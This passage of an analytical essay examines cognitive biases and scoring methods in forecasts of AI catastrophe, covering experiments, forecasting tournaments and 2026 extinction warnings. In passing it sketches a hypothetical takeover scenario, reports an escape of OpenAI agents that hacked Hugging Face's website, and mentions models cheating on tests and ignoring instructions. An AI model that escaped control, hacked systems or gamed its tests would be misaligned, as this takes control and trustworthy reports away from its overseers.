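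People who neglect probability can also worry too little. They often sort situations into safe and unsafe and treat the safe ones as having no risk. In one study, people learned that their chance of dying in a car accident was 0.00000025 per trip, and 90% said they wouldn't wear a seat belt. Over 40,000 trips, the same risk adds up to 1%. The LEAP experts' 0.3% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 is just as easy to round down to zero, and a person who does this every few years will never arrive at the experts' 5% for the century.

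### Scenarios that seem likelier than their parts

A story can make an event seem more probable by explaining how it might come about. *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) showed this with 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would both invade Poland and suspend relations with the United States.

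A Soviet invasion of Poland and a suspension of US-Soviet diplomatic relations can't be likelier together than the suspension alone. Yet the average estimate (a geometric mean, which limits the effect of extreme answers) was 0.47% for both events and 0.14% for the suspension alone. Psychologists call this error the conjunction fallacy. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find it more natural to ask how likely the effect would be if the cause occurred than how likely both are to occur. An invasion would probably have led to a suspension, and that high conditional probability seems to raise the estimate for the two events together.

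No single analyst gave contradictory answers, since each saw only one version, and many would probably have noticed the contradiction if they had seen both. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has argued more broadly that such biases aren't biases. Kahneman and Tversky reply in *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions* (1996) that people make large and systematic errors even about frequencies, such as how many words of a certain kind a page contains. Either way, if you read only a detailed scenario and never consider its ending separately, your estimate may be too high.

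Suppose a story about AI has five steps. A company automates its research, the resulting system acquires goals that nobody intended, the company's tests miss them, officials fail to intervene, and the system takes control. If each step has an 80% chance, given the ones before, the chance of the whole story is:

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.33, or 33%

A reader who nods at every step could easily finish the story feeling about 80% sure of the ending.

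A critic who works out the 33% can make the opposite mistake of treating it as the total risk, when it is the chance of only one route to disaster. If there were ten other routes, each with an independent 4% chance and none with much of a story, the chance of at least one happening would be 1 − 0.96¹⁰, or about 34%, slightly more than the chance of the gripping story. Tversky and Kahneman also warn about this error. They say that scenarios make an outcome that comes from a chain of likely steps, such as the success of a plan, seem more likely than an equally probable outcome that can happen in many unlikely ways, such as the plan's failure.

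Optimists also tell stories with many steps, in which an evaluator spots a dangerous ability, the company reports it, the government acts and rival companies comply. Each step sounds reasonable, so the plan may feel much safer than it is.

Vivid stories can also direct attention to the wrong danger. An academic interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said that thought experiments about superintelligence are vivid and easy to talk about, but that this doesn't show where the greatest risk lies. Gradual disempowerment, for example, might receive less attention because it has no villain and no decisive moment.

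### Optimism bias

In 1980, the psychologist Neil Weinstein asked more than 250 American students to compare their own chances of various events with those of their classmates. On average, they thought they were more likely than their classmates to enjoy good fortune, such as a well-paid job, and less likely to suffer misfortunes, such as a heart attack, though this can't have been true of all of them. Sunstein gives this tendency, called optimism bias, as one reason why people overlook many small risks entirely.

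Weinstein's students compared themselves with other people. That comparison doesn't apply to extinction, in which everyone dies, so his result doesn't directly show that people underestimate that risk. It may be more relevant to companies. An executive makes much the same comparison as the students if they accept that careless developers could cause a catastrophe but are sure that their own company would be the careful one.

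People also sometimes treat a risk as insignificant to relieve the discomfort of living with it, as Sunstein notes. This could affect AI researchers, who would otherwise have to believe that their work might kill their families. But Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that more senior employees at AI companies were generally more concerned, according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*. If denial were the main influence on their views, the people who had invested most in the work would probably be the calmest.

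Optimists can accuse pessimists of Schubert's sleepwalk bias, which is underestimating other people's efforts to respond to danger, and pessimists can reply that optimism bias leads optimists to overestimate those efforts.

### Experiments with AI stories

Some critics worry less that extinction stories are inaccurate than that they distract people from AI's present harms. *Big bang, low bar* discusses a 2023 editorial in which *Nature* urged people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether such stories distract people in this way, using 10,800 participants in the United States and the United Kingdom.

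Hoes and Gilardi ran three experiments between February and June 2024. Some participants read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. To keep the style constant, Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines to sound like the *New York Times*. Participants then rated different outcomes.

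The extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing an existential disaster, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. There was no consistent sign that they cared less about present harms. In the first experiment, they also rated AI as more capable of causing present harms. In the second, they rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which gives the critics some support, but this effect did not appear in the third and largest experiment.

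Participants scored each danger separately, so they could be very worried about all of them. A government office with ten staff can't give every danger that much attention. As *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out, the result is evidence against the idea that extinction stories distract individuals, but it leaves open whether those stories affect funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

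Participants also thought existential disasters were less likely than present harms, but rated their impact as about equal. This is strange, because the end of humanity would presumably have a far greater impact than biased software. Perhaps they considered both "very bad", and a ten-point scale had no room for the difference. If so, people who rate a danger in this way may be as insensitive to its size as Rottenstreich and Hsee's participants were to its probability.

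Extinction also seems to be a poor recruiting message. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and children were the strongest themes, while extinction was the weakest in every demographic group. They suggest that people avoid reminders of death, care more about dangers they can relate to their own lives, and have trouble grasping exponential growth, which may make *AI 2027* seem unrealistic to many readers. Vivid detail can therefore make a scenario easier to dismiss, particularly if the scenario resembles a film.

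Several members of this team work for organisations that want the public to demand action on AI, and their advice shows how advocates can deliberately use these biases. They recommend vivid stories of present harm "regardless of how common they may be". Such stories could be effective in winning support for a law, but they would be a very poor way to teach people how large the risks are.

### An evening at Harvard

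An audience that has chosen to hear about extinction may react differently. In March 2026, Nate Soares gave a short talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments he had collected beforehand, and the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers that 89 of the roughly 180 attendees gave before and after the event.

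Attendees' mean estimate of the probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of attendees didn't change their answer. The median rose more, from 50% to 70%, because attendees chose from seven ranges and the median moved from one range to the next.

| Familiarity with the topic beforehand | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% |
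| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% |

Newcomers also gained the most confidence in their answers. This could mean that people are easily swayed by a persuasive speaker, or that they learned something important for the first time. The results would look the same in either case. The experts had presumably heard the arguments already, and the 20% who became less worried were two people.

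Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people who attend such events aren't typical. These attendees' initial median estimate was ten times the 5% that AI researchers gave in 2023 on a similar question. Attendees also had to assume that companies would proceed largely unimpeded, so their answers were conditional forecasts that left out most of the possible response. The study had no control group, one of the two researchers gave the talk, and some attendees may have felt they ought to look persuaded. A second survey several months later would show whether the change lasted, and an equally good talk by an optimist would show whether newcomers move towards whoever they hear first.

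### September 2026

Six months after the Harvard event, warnings of human extinction from AI reached a far larger audience. On 8 September, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He accused the company and OpenAI of racing to superintelligence and "gambling with our lives", and wrote that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger publicly agreed that he and his colleagues believed AI could kill all humans, and estimated the probability at more than 10% within the next decade.

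Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reported that Coxon's post had over 110 million views within the week, and later counts passed 150 million. Earlier warnings had spread much less widely. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compares it with two other resignations. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 had 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 had about a million in its first 48 hours. Leike was much more senior than Coxon and made a similar complaint about safety.

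The argument had hardly changed, so something else must explain most of the difference. The public had turned against data centres over the year, and 77% of respondents in one survey were worried about higher electricity prices. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, also points to the recent escape of OpenAI's agents, which had hacked the website of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. After the escape, people could picture an AI system out of control by remembering a news story, rather than having to think of a film.

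People judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. Tversky and Kahneman asked people how many seven-letter words ending in "-ing" they would expect to find in four pages of a novel, and the median guess was 13.4. When they asked others the same question about seven-letter words with "n" in the sixth place, the median was 4.7. Every seven-letter word ending in "-ing" has "n" in the sixth place, but words ending in "-ing" are easier to think of.

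In an availability cascade, a fear spreads through a whole society by repetition. Each time someone repeats it, the danger becomes easier to call to mind and therefore seems more plausible, so more people repeat it. The idea comes from Timur Kuran and Sunstein, and Lichtenberg applies it to Coxon's post. A cascade can amplify a true warning as easily as a false one, so the post's number of views is not evidence for or against its warning.

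A related process, the information cascade, can mislead people who reason perfectly well. Suppose there is an even chance that a danger is real, and each person has a private clue that is right 60% of the time. People give their opinions in turn. If the first two have clues that point to danger and say so, a third person whose clue points to safety should still think there is a 60% chance of danger, because there are two clues against one. So should everyone who comes later with a clue that points to safety. A million people might therefore agree based on only two clues. If there were no danger, there would be a 16% chance that the first two clues were both wrong.

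The researchers who backed Coxon had more information than the crowd. Several confirmed his claim that people inside the companies believe AI could kill everyone, which was easy for colleagues to check, but their confirmation does not show that the belief is true. Hubinger, Marks and other Anthropic researchers work together and know many of the same things, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among people who had never met.

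Paul Christiano's statement may be the most informative. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) notes that he had long believed AI would advance fairly gradually and that people would make it safe, but now saw a meaningful risk of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. This change of view makes his warning harder to attribute to temperament.

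The best-known dismissal came from Emil Michael, the chief technology officer of the US Defense Department. According to The Next Web, he said that it was easy to get caught up in "this sort of doom loop" and that Coxon had gathered all the fears into one well-written tweet. His description of how the post spread is fairly close to an availability cascade, but it barely addresses the post's argument. Michael thought that the free market, cooperation within the industry and engagement with government could reduce the harms, which is the assumption about institutions that pessimists dispute. He wasn't a neutral observer, since his department was in a legal dispute with Anthropic over safeguards on military uses of its models.

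Other critics made the better point that Coxon's post was vague. Forlini complains that it named no project to stop, specific misconduct or law to pass. Readers who couldn't evaluate the technical claim had little to judge it by except Coxon's former job and evident alarm.

### What 10% meant inside and outside the laboratories

Axios suggests that people in AI laboratories can use "a 10% chance of doom" as shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. People outside the laboratories heard it as a safety warning. Few passengers would board a plane if the manufacturer's head of safety warned them of a one in ten chance of catastrophe.

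An estimate of extinction risk can reflect a researcher's ignorance and still be the risk that decision-makers face. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a five in six chance that advanced AI is fairly easy to control, with a 2% risk of extinction, and a one in six chance that it is very hard to control, with a 50% risk. The overall probability is 5/6 × 2% + 1/6 × 50%, which is 10%. The researcher doesn't believe the risk is 10% in either case, but anyone who accepts these figures and has to decide today whether to go ahead faces a 10% chance of extinction if they do.

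The comparison with a plane also misleads. If one in ten planes of some model had crashed, more study wouldn't make the next passenger's odds look much better or worse, but the AI researcher's 10% could fall to 2% or rise to 50% once people learned how hard the problem is. That is a strong reason to find out before going ahead, which most listeners probably missed when they heard the laboratories' version of the number.

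Hubinger said that AI "could" kill all humans, which is consistent with any probability above zero, and gave a probability in a separate statement. A frightened reader may have remembered the outcome and forgotten the probability, as research on probability neglect would predict. An irritated reader may have taken the statement as a prediction that everyone would die by 2030, and rejected that prediction.

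Geoffrey Hinton regards probabilities of AI catastrophe as wild guesses, but in September he told the BBC that 10% seemed "a not unreasonable estimate".

### Whether pessimism is more emotional than optimism

This claim holds only if fear distorts high forecasts more than comfort, enthusiasm or irritation distort low ones, and the evidence doesn't show that. Liking a technology makes people see it as less risky, and hope, like fear, can make them neglect probabilities. Anger can also make people more optimistic. In experiments, angry participants estimated risks as lower than frightened participants did, even when something unrelated had made them angry. Someone angry at "doomers" may therefore underestimate the danger while believing they are thinking clearly.

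Tone is also a poor guide to whether an argument is sound. "Companies have good commercial reasons to keep their systems under control" sounds more analytical than "we are all going to die". But it depends on those reasons still being strong enough when a rival is two months behind, and the calm tone makes that assumption easy to miss. Dismissals can also be emotive. According to *Big bang, low bar*, *Nature*'s editorial called stories about existential risk "fearmongering" and the *Washington Post* quoted critics who compared the concern to a religion, but neither label identifies a false premise.

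Gary Marcus, an AI researcher who takes cyberattacks and disinformation seriously, told Business Insider that he knew of no realistic scenario in which AI killed all humans. This is a reasonable challenge to people who say AI could do so, but it is weaker evidence that AI couldn't, because an outcome that someone can't picture will feel improbable whether or not it is. Pessimists who treat a detailed scenario as proof are also judging probability by how easily they can picture the outcome.

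There is some truth in the accusation, since many people who read Coxon's post must have become frightened without learning anything new about AI. But their fear isn't evidence for or against a high forecast, just as a child's nightmare about a house fire isn't evidence about whether the wiring is faulty.

It is easy to overcorrect after learning that someone's fear of AI came from a story. Suppose you think the risk is 5%, then raise your estimate to 10% because a friend is very worried. If you later discover that your friend's worry came entirely from a film, you should go back to 5%. The discovery isn't evidence that AI is safe, so it gives you no reason to go down to 0.1%.

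Researchers could test the accusation more directly by giving worried and unworried forecasters the same question in dull and vivid wording, then comparing how far each group's answers moved. They could also change a stated probability tenfold and see whose answers changed. The 2023 survey of AI researchers showed that wording shifts answers somewhat, but it wasn't designed to compare optimists with pessimists.

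### When fear is informative

Feelings can improve decisions as well as distort them. Finucane and colleagues describe the neurologist Antonio Damasio's theory that people learn to attach good or bad feelings to the outcomes they imagine, which make their decisions quicker and more accurate. People with certain kinds of brain damage lack such feelings and make worse choices. Fear can also make someone examine a danger they would otherwise have ignored, and the examination may be sound even though fear prompted it.

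Sunstein criticises people who concentrate on the worst case, but he says it may be sensible to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad when nobody can assign probabilities to the outcomes. AI catastrophe is arguably such a case, because there is so little to base a probability on. But the rule doesn't settle much by itself, because people disagree about the worst outcome of each option. An advocate of halting AI development thinks the worst outcome of continuing is extinction. An opponent might say that a halt could let a dictatorship that secretly ignored it build superintelligence first, with an equally terrible result.

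It also matters who is afraid. According to The Next Web, Coxon left Anthropic two months before he would have received his shares. Giving up the shares is good evidence that his fear is sincere rather than marketing, but he could still be wrong.

Experience is a better reason to trust a feeling, if it let the person learn from mistakes. A firefighter who senses that a floor is about to collapse has been in many burning buildings and found out each time what happened next. No AI researcher has had that kind of practice at predicting extinction. But some have spent years watching models cheat on tests and ignore instructions, and could often check what a model had done. Their uneasy feeling that a particular model is hiding something deserves more weight than their feeling about what AI will do to the world by 2036.

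## How well catastrophe forecasts can be checked and how forecasters have scored

A weather forecaster's calibration is easy to check because they make hundreds of forecasts a year and each one resolves the next day. An AI catastrophe would probably happen once, if at all, so nobody can check a forecast for 2100 this way. Researchers can score people who forecast AI catastrophe on questions that resolve sooner, such as how quickly AI improves, but it is unclear how much a good score on those questions should raise trust in their catastrophe forecasts.

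### What one safe century would prove

Forecasting researchers mostly use two scores. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome:

Brier score = (*p* − *o*)²

Here *p* is the stated probability, and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. Lower scores are better on both measures.

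Both scores are "proper", which means forecasters can expect to get their best score by stating what they really believe. Someone who believes a risk is 20% expects a Brier score of 0.16 if they say 20%, and about 0.20 if they say 0.12%.

Those were the median forecasts of existential catastrophe by 2100 from the concerned and sceptical groups in the 2023 study. They would score as follows.

| Forecast | Brier score if 2100 arrives safely | Log score if 2100 arrives safely | Brier score after a catastrophe | Log score after a catastrophe |
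|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12% | 0.0000014 | 0.001 | 0.998 | 6.73 |
| 20% | 0.04 | 0.22 | 0.64 | 1.61 |

The sceptic wins if humanity reaches 2100 safely. But the sceptic would have an 80% chance of winning even if the risk had been 20% all along. To find out how strongly a safe century favours one forecast over the other, divide the probabilities that they gave to it:

0.9988 / 0.80 = 1.25

If no catastrophe happens by the end of the century, the evidence will therefore favour the sceptic's lower forecast by only about 1.25 to 1. Someone who began undecided between the two forecasts would then be 56% sure of the lower one. A catastrophe would favour the higher forecast by 167 to 1, but there might be no survivors to use that evidence.

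Forecasts with earlier deadlines help even less in telling which forecasters are more accurate. In the 2022 tournament, the AI experts gave an AI catastrophe by 2030 a 0.35% chance, and the superforecasters gave it 0.01%. If the world reaches 2031 without one, the result will favour the superforecasters by a likelihood ratio of 1.003 to 1.

Many comparable forecasts would settle the matter, but the number is large when both probabilities are small. The tournament's medians for extinction from AI by 2100 were 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts. Suppose that two forecasters had given those same probabilities to each of *n* separate dangers, and that none of the dangers struck. The evidence for the lower figure would then be:

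(0.9962 / 0.97)ⁿ to 1

To reach 20 to 1, a fairly ordinary standard of proof, *n* has to be 113. But if the lower figure were right, there would still be a 35% chance that at least one of the 113 dangers struck and made the result less clear. A test with less than a 5% chance of picking the wrong figure, whichever figure was right, would need about 210 dangers. It would accept 3% if three or more struck, and 0.38% otherwise. The dangers would also have to be independent, and somebody would have to follow each one for most of a century.

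The gap between 0.12% and 20% is easier to test, because 14 safe outcomes would be enough to favor the lower forecast by 20 to 1. But this century will happen only once, so forecasters can't observe 14 independent outcomes either.

The choice of score matters for very small probabilities. If a disaster happened, a forecaster who had said 0.38% would get a Brier score of 0.992, and one who had said 0.0038% would get 0.9999, which is almost the same despite a hundredfold disagreement. Their logarithmic scores would be 5.6 and 10.2. This is a good reason to use the logarithmic score in tournaments on rare disasters, though with either score the comparison has to wait for a disaster.

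### Skill at the wrong odds

Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions with much less extreme odds. In tournaments for the US intelligence community, organisers chose questions that would resolve soon and that they thought had a 10% to 90% chance of a yes. *False Dichotomy Alert* (Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, 2022) reports that over four years and more than 400 questions, the winning programme's average Brier scores were 25% to 70% lower than those of its rivals, who included analysts with access to classified information.

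Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who led that research, and his co-authors were replying to Nassim Taleb, who wrote *The Black Swan* and had called the programme a masquerade. Taleb argued that success on ordinary questions is worth little if forecasters miss the rare event that causes most of the damage. Tetlock and his colleagues concede much of this. They see sound statistical reasons to expect their methods to help less as events become rarer, and as of 2022 nobody had tested how rare events must be before the methods stop helping. But they reply that society can't prepare for every danger, so it has to set priorities, which depend on probabilities whether or not anyone states them.

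That is a good reason to make the forecasts, but it doesn't make the 0.12% figure more reliable. Karger told 80,000 Hours that researchers don't know how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events, and that the tournament's numbers could be too high or too low.

### Paying people to predict each other

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, proposed the method that the tournament's organisers used for dates after 2030. Forecasters with strong records work in separate teams, and each earns a larger prize the closer they come to predicting another team's median forecast. If they expect the other team to work out the answer carefully, their best strategy is to do the same.

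Paying forecasters only when they agree can reward lazy answers as much as careful ones. If three people each forecast how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and win money only if their answers match, they win the same amount whether they all say 500 million after serious modelling, 100 million after a quick web search, or zero without thinking. Karger and colleagues show that the lazy answers stop paying if everyone knows that at least one person always does the work and everyone expects careful people to reach the same answer.

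Careful people disagree about AI risk. After eight weeks of work, the two groups in the 2023 study gave estimates that differed by a factor of 167. With disagreement this wide, a forecaster who wants the prize has to guess which kind of person dominates the other team rather than estimate the risk itself.

Karger and colleagues list several other weaknesses. Forecasters may adjust their answers to match a bias they expect in others, friends on different teams may collude, and people may ignore information they think nobody else has. To address the last problem, they propose using large teams. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. But large teams don't help with an AI company's confidential test results, which an outsider has almost no chance of finding.

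The main evidence for the method comes from an experiment in June 2021. After exclusions, 1,284 online participants forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, such as COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. One group could win prizes for accuracy, another for matching a panel of superforecasters, and a third only by lottery. The median error scores, where lower is better, were −0.53 for the accuracy group, −0.52 for the matching group and −0.34 for the lottery group. The matching group therefore did about as well as the accuracy group, although it did slightly worse on a second measure that used the full range of each forecast.

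The experiment was easier than the real task. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) notes that the experiment's design was closer to a different method, in which people try to match a trustworthy stand-in for the truth. The superforecasters on the panel were competing for separate prizes for accurate forecasts about the end of the month. When the question is about 2100, no one on any team is scored against the outcome, so an error that everyone shares goes unpenalized.

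Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock accept in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that researchers should treat such scores warily, as imperfect substitutes for real outcomes. They recommend combining the scores with early indicators that resolve within a few years, and using simulated worlds to train people to judge probabilities below 1%. Both would help, though the indicators would help only if they are early signs of the catastrophe.

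### The tournament's record so far

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. They covered AI benchmarks, bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy and carbon capture. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*, superforecasters and experts answering in their own field were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. A sample of the educated public did far worse.

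Individual participants didn't beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. Many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly, which suits both rules. The rules also call for caution, because a forecaster who always predicted no change would give AI catastrophe a probability of zero every year and have a perfect record until a catastrophe happened.

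The participants' median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical participant's, though it still didn't beat trend extrapolation. Taking a median cancels errors in opposite directions, but it doesn't correct a mistake that most forecasters share.

Both groups made the same mistake about AI, and the superforecasters' was larger. The table gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the outcomes that occurred.

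| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of mathematics problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Each result favours the experts by between about 2 and 4 to 1. If the four results were independent, together they would favour the experts by roughly 65 to 1, which is far stronger evidence than a century without catastrophe could provide about the catastrophe forecasts. But the results are correlated, because language models improved unexpectedly fast at nearly everything, so the true figure could be not much above 4 to 1. The results are also evidence only about who understood AI progress.

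The experts were less accurate than the superforecasters on green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, against forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. On both AI and green technology, experts expected faster progress than superforecasters did. One explanation is that people who work on a technology are more optimistic about it, and that this optimism happened to be accurate for AI but not for green technology.

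The organisers had hoped that short-range accuracy would show whose long-range forecasts to trust, but so far it hasn't. The correlations between participants' accuracy and their estimates of the long-term risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. With only 38 questions this is a weak test, and more questions will resolve in 2030. Until then, the data don't support preferring the superforecasters' 0.38% because superforecasters are more accurate, or the experts' 3% because the experts were less wrong about AI.

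### Older records

Tetlock's earlier research is the usual reason for distrusting confident experts. For his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, he collected about 82,000 forecasts from 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics for a living. On average, these experts did little better than chance and worse than simple extrapolation. Events they called impossible or nearly impossible happened about 15% of the time.

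Experts' style of thinking mattered more to their accuracy than their beliefs did. Borrowing terms from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, Tetlock called experts "hedgehogs" if they explained everything with one big idea and "foxes" if they combined several. The hedgehogs did worse than the foxes, and they did worst on long-range questions in their own speciality.

Tetlock's result applies to both sides of the AI debate. The claim that any superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone is one big idea, and so is the claim that AI will spread like electricity. Because the result is an average over many people and topics, it is a reason to discount the confidence of people who rely heavily on either idea, but it can't show that either idea is false.

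A later study by Tetlock and others found some skill in long-range forecasts. In 1988 and 1997, they asked specialists and generalists to predict changes up to 25 years ahead. The specialists were better at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but no better at predicting which borders would change. Expertise may therefore help in forecasting some slow processes but not others. Forecasters could learn from past cases on both topics, but there are no past cases of human extinction.

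People also settle disagreements about the future with bets, but the most famous one shows how little a single bet can prove. In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. In 1980 the economist Julian Simon bet Ehrlich and two colleagues that five metals of their choice, worth $1,000 in total, would be cheaper in ten years after adjusting for inflation. Over that decade the world's population grew by about 800 million, but all five metals became cheaper, and in 1990 Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.

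The economists Katherine Kiel, Victor Matheson and Kevin Golembiewski later checked metal prices over more than a century and found that Ehrlich would have won the same bet in most ten-year periods. Simon was partly lucky in his decade, though his admirers still cite the result as a defeat for pessimism. The analysis doesn't support Ehrlich's prediction of mass starvation, because metal prices were a poor measure of it. A bet on AI benchmarks would be a poor test of extinction forecasts for the same reason.

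Past predictions of nuclear war show why a warning should include a probability. In 1960 the novelist and physicist C. P. Snow said it was certain that some nuclear bombs would go off within ten years, in war or by accident. If he meant 100%, the forecast's failure gives him an infinitely bad logarithmic score, which no later success could repair. President Kennedy is said to have put the chance of war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even. The peaceful outcome was only about 1.5 to 2 times as likely under a forecast of 1% as under Kennedy's. He may have been far too pessimistic, but the absence of war is only weak evidence of that.

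### Forecasts of AI since 2025

The most recent scores are for forecasts of AI progress. In October 2026, Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, compared 18 months of forecasts with actual progress in his article *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts had underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, but a reader who took their "in six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done well.

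Todd forecast faster AI progress than most people did, but his forecasts were still too low. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. Models reached 94% by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent did not expect AI to solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, until about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, about 28 years earlier than the median forecast. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November.

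Todd thinks he made two mistakes in early 2025. He doubted that the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so he forecast a rate between that trend and the older, slower one. He also misread benchmark scores, where going from 2% to 4% can take as much improvement as going from 10% to 20%. Someone who sees the first jump and expects scores to keep rising by two points a year will greatly underestimate the next few jumps.

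Some forecasts were more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the median respondent in another survey expected 40% on FrontierMath by the end of 2025, and models scored 40.7%. The respondents were also about right on a test of AI research skills and fairly close on two others. They badly underestimated scores only on a cybersecurity test, by 20 percentage points. Todd's claim that "almost everyone" predicted progress that was too slow may therefore depend a little on whose forecasts one counts.

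Forecasters' accuracy also depends on what they were forecasting. They underestimated how quickly AI's capabilities would improve but were roughly right about its economic effects. According to Todd, he and most other forecasters expected no large effects on economic output or employment by now, and there haven't been any.

### AI models as forecasters

ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI models with superforecasters on yes-or-no questions, some drawn from data series such as share prices and others from prediction markets and similar sites. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best, from Cassi AI, was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions.

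The finding that Cassi's system was "indistinguishable" from superforecasters does not show that they were equally accurate. A test of whether the system was less accurate gave a p-value of 0.41, so the data were consistent with no difference or a modest difference in either direction. The superforecasters had answered their questions in 2024, and the institute had to estimate statistically how they would have done on the newer questions.

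Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares the models with people who stopped taking part two years ago. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the result, but its objections are specific enough to check. The superforecasters worked mostly alone and rarely updated their answers, although working in teams is part of what makes them accurate. Some models may also have copied the market prices included in their instructions. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* quotes the benchmark's managers, who found that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices and that 26 of its 122 answers matched them exactly.

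*The copier line*, a forum analysis, tested how much copying the market price could explain. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than copying would have, and none did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests.

Even so, a tournament with current human forecasters suggests that bots and professionals are nearly equal. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professionals from the forecasting site Metaculus beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question, a difference well within the range of chance. Professionals had won by about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

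The Forecasting Research Institute cites the ForecastBench result as a reason to take AI models' catastrophe forecasts seriously. The result is limited evidence, because the models have caught up with superforecasters on mostly short-range questions, and among the tournament's participants, accuracy on short-range questions had no clear relation to views on long-term risk. A model that relies on market prices would also have few informative prices for extinction risk, since nobody can collect on a bet that humanity will die out.

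### From slow forecasts to low ones

Many people conclude that if forecasters underestimated AI progress, they must be underestimating the risk of catastrophe too. Forecasters do raise their risk estimates when asked to assume faster progress. The LEAP experts' probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 rose from 5% to 10%, and the tournament superforecasters' probability of extinction from any cause by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%.

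By the forecasters' own estimates, correcting the mistake about progress would multiply the risk by two to five, which wouldn't close a gap of a hundredfold or more. The sceptics in the 2023 study already gave a 90% chance to AI outperforming people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100. Raising that chance to 100% would increase a risk forecast of 0.12% to only about 0.13%, unless AI's earlier arrival also made the response more likely to fail.

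The inference needs evidence that people who underestimate how fast AI capabilities will advance also underestimate the harm AI will do. The little evidence available is mixed. In the biology studies, AI matched top virologists on a test sooner than forecasters expected, but it helped beginners in a laboratory less than they expected.

The forecasters' conditional estimates could also be wrong. Someone who badly misjudged when powerful AI would arrive may not have thought very hard about what it would do. That would be a reason to widen the range of plausible risks in both directions, though there is more room above a forecast of 0.12% than below it.

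### What false alarms prove

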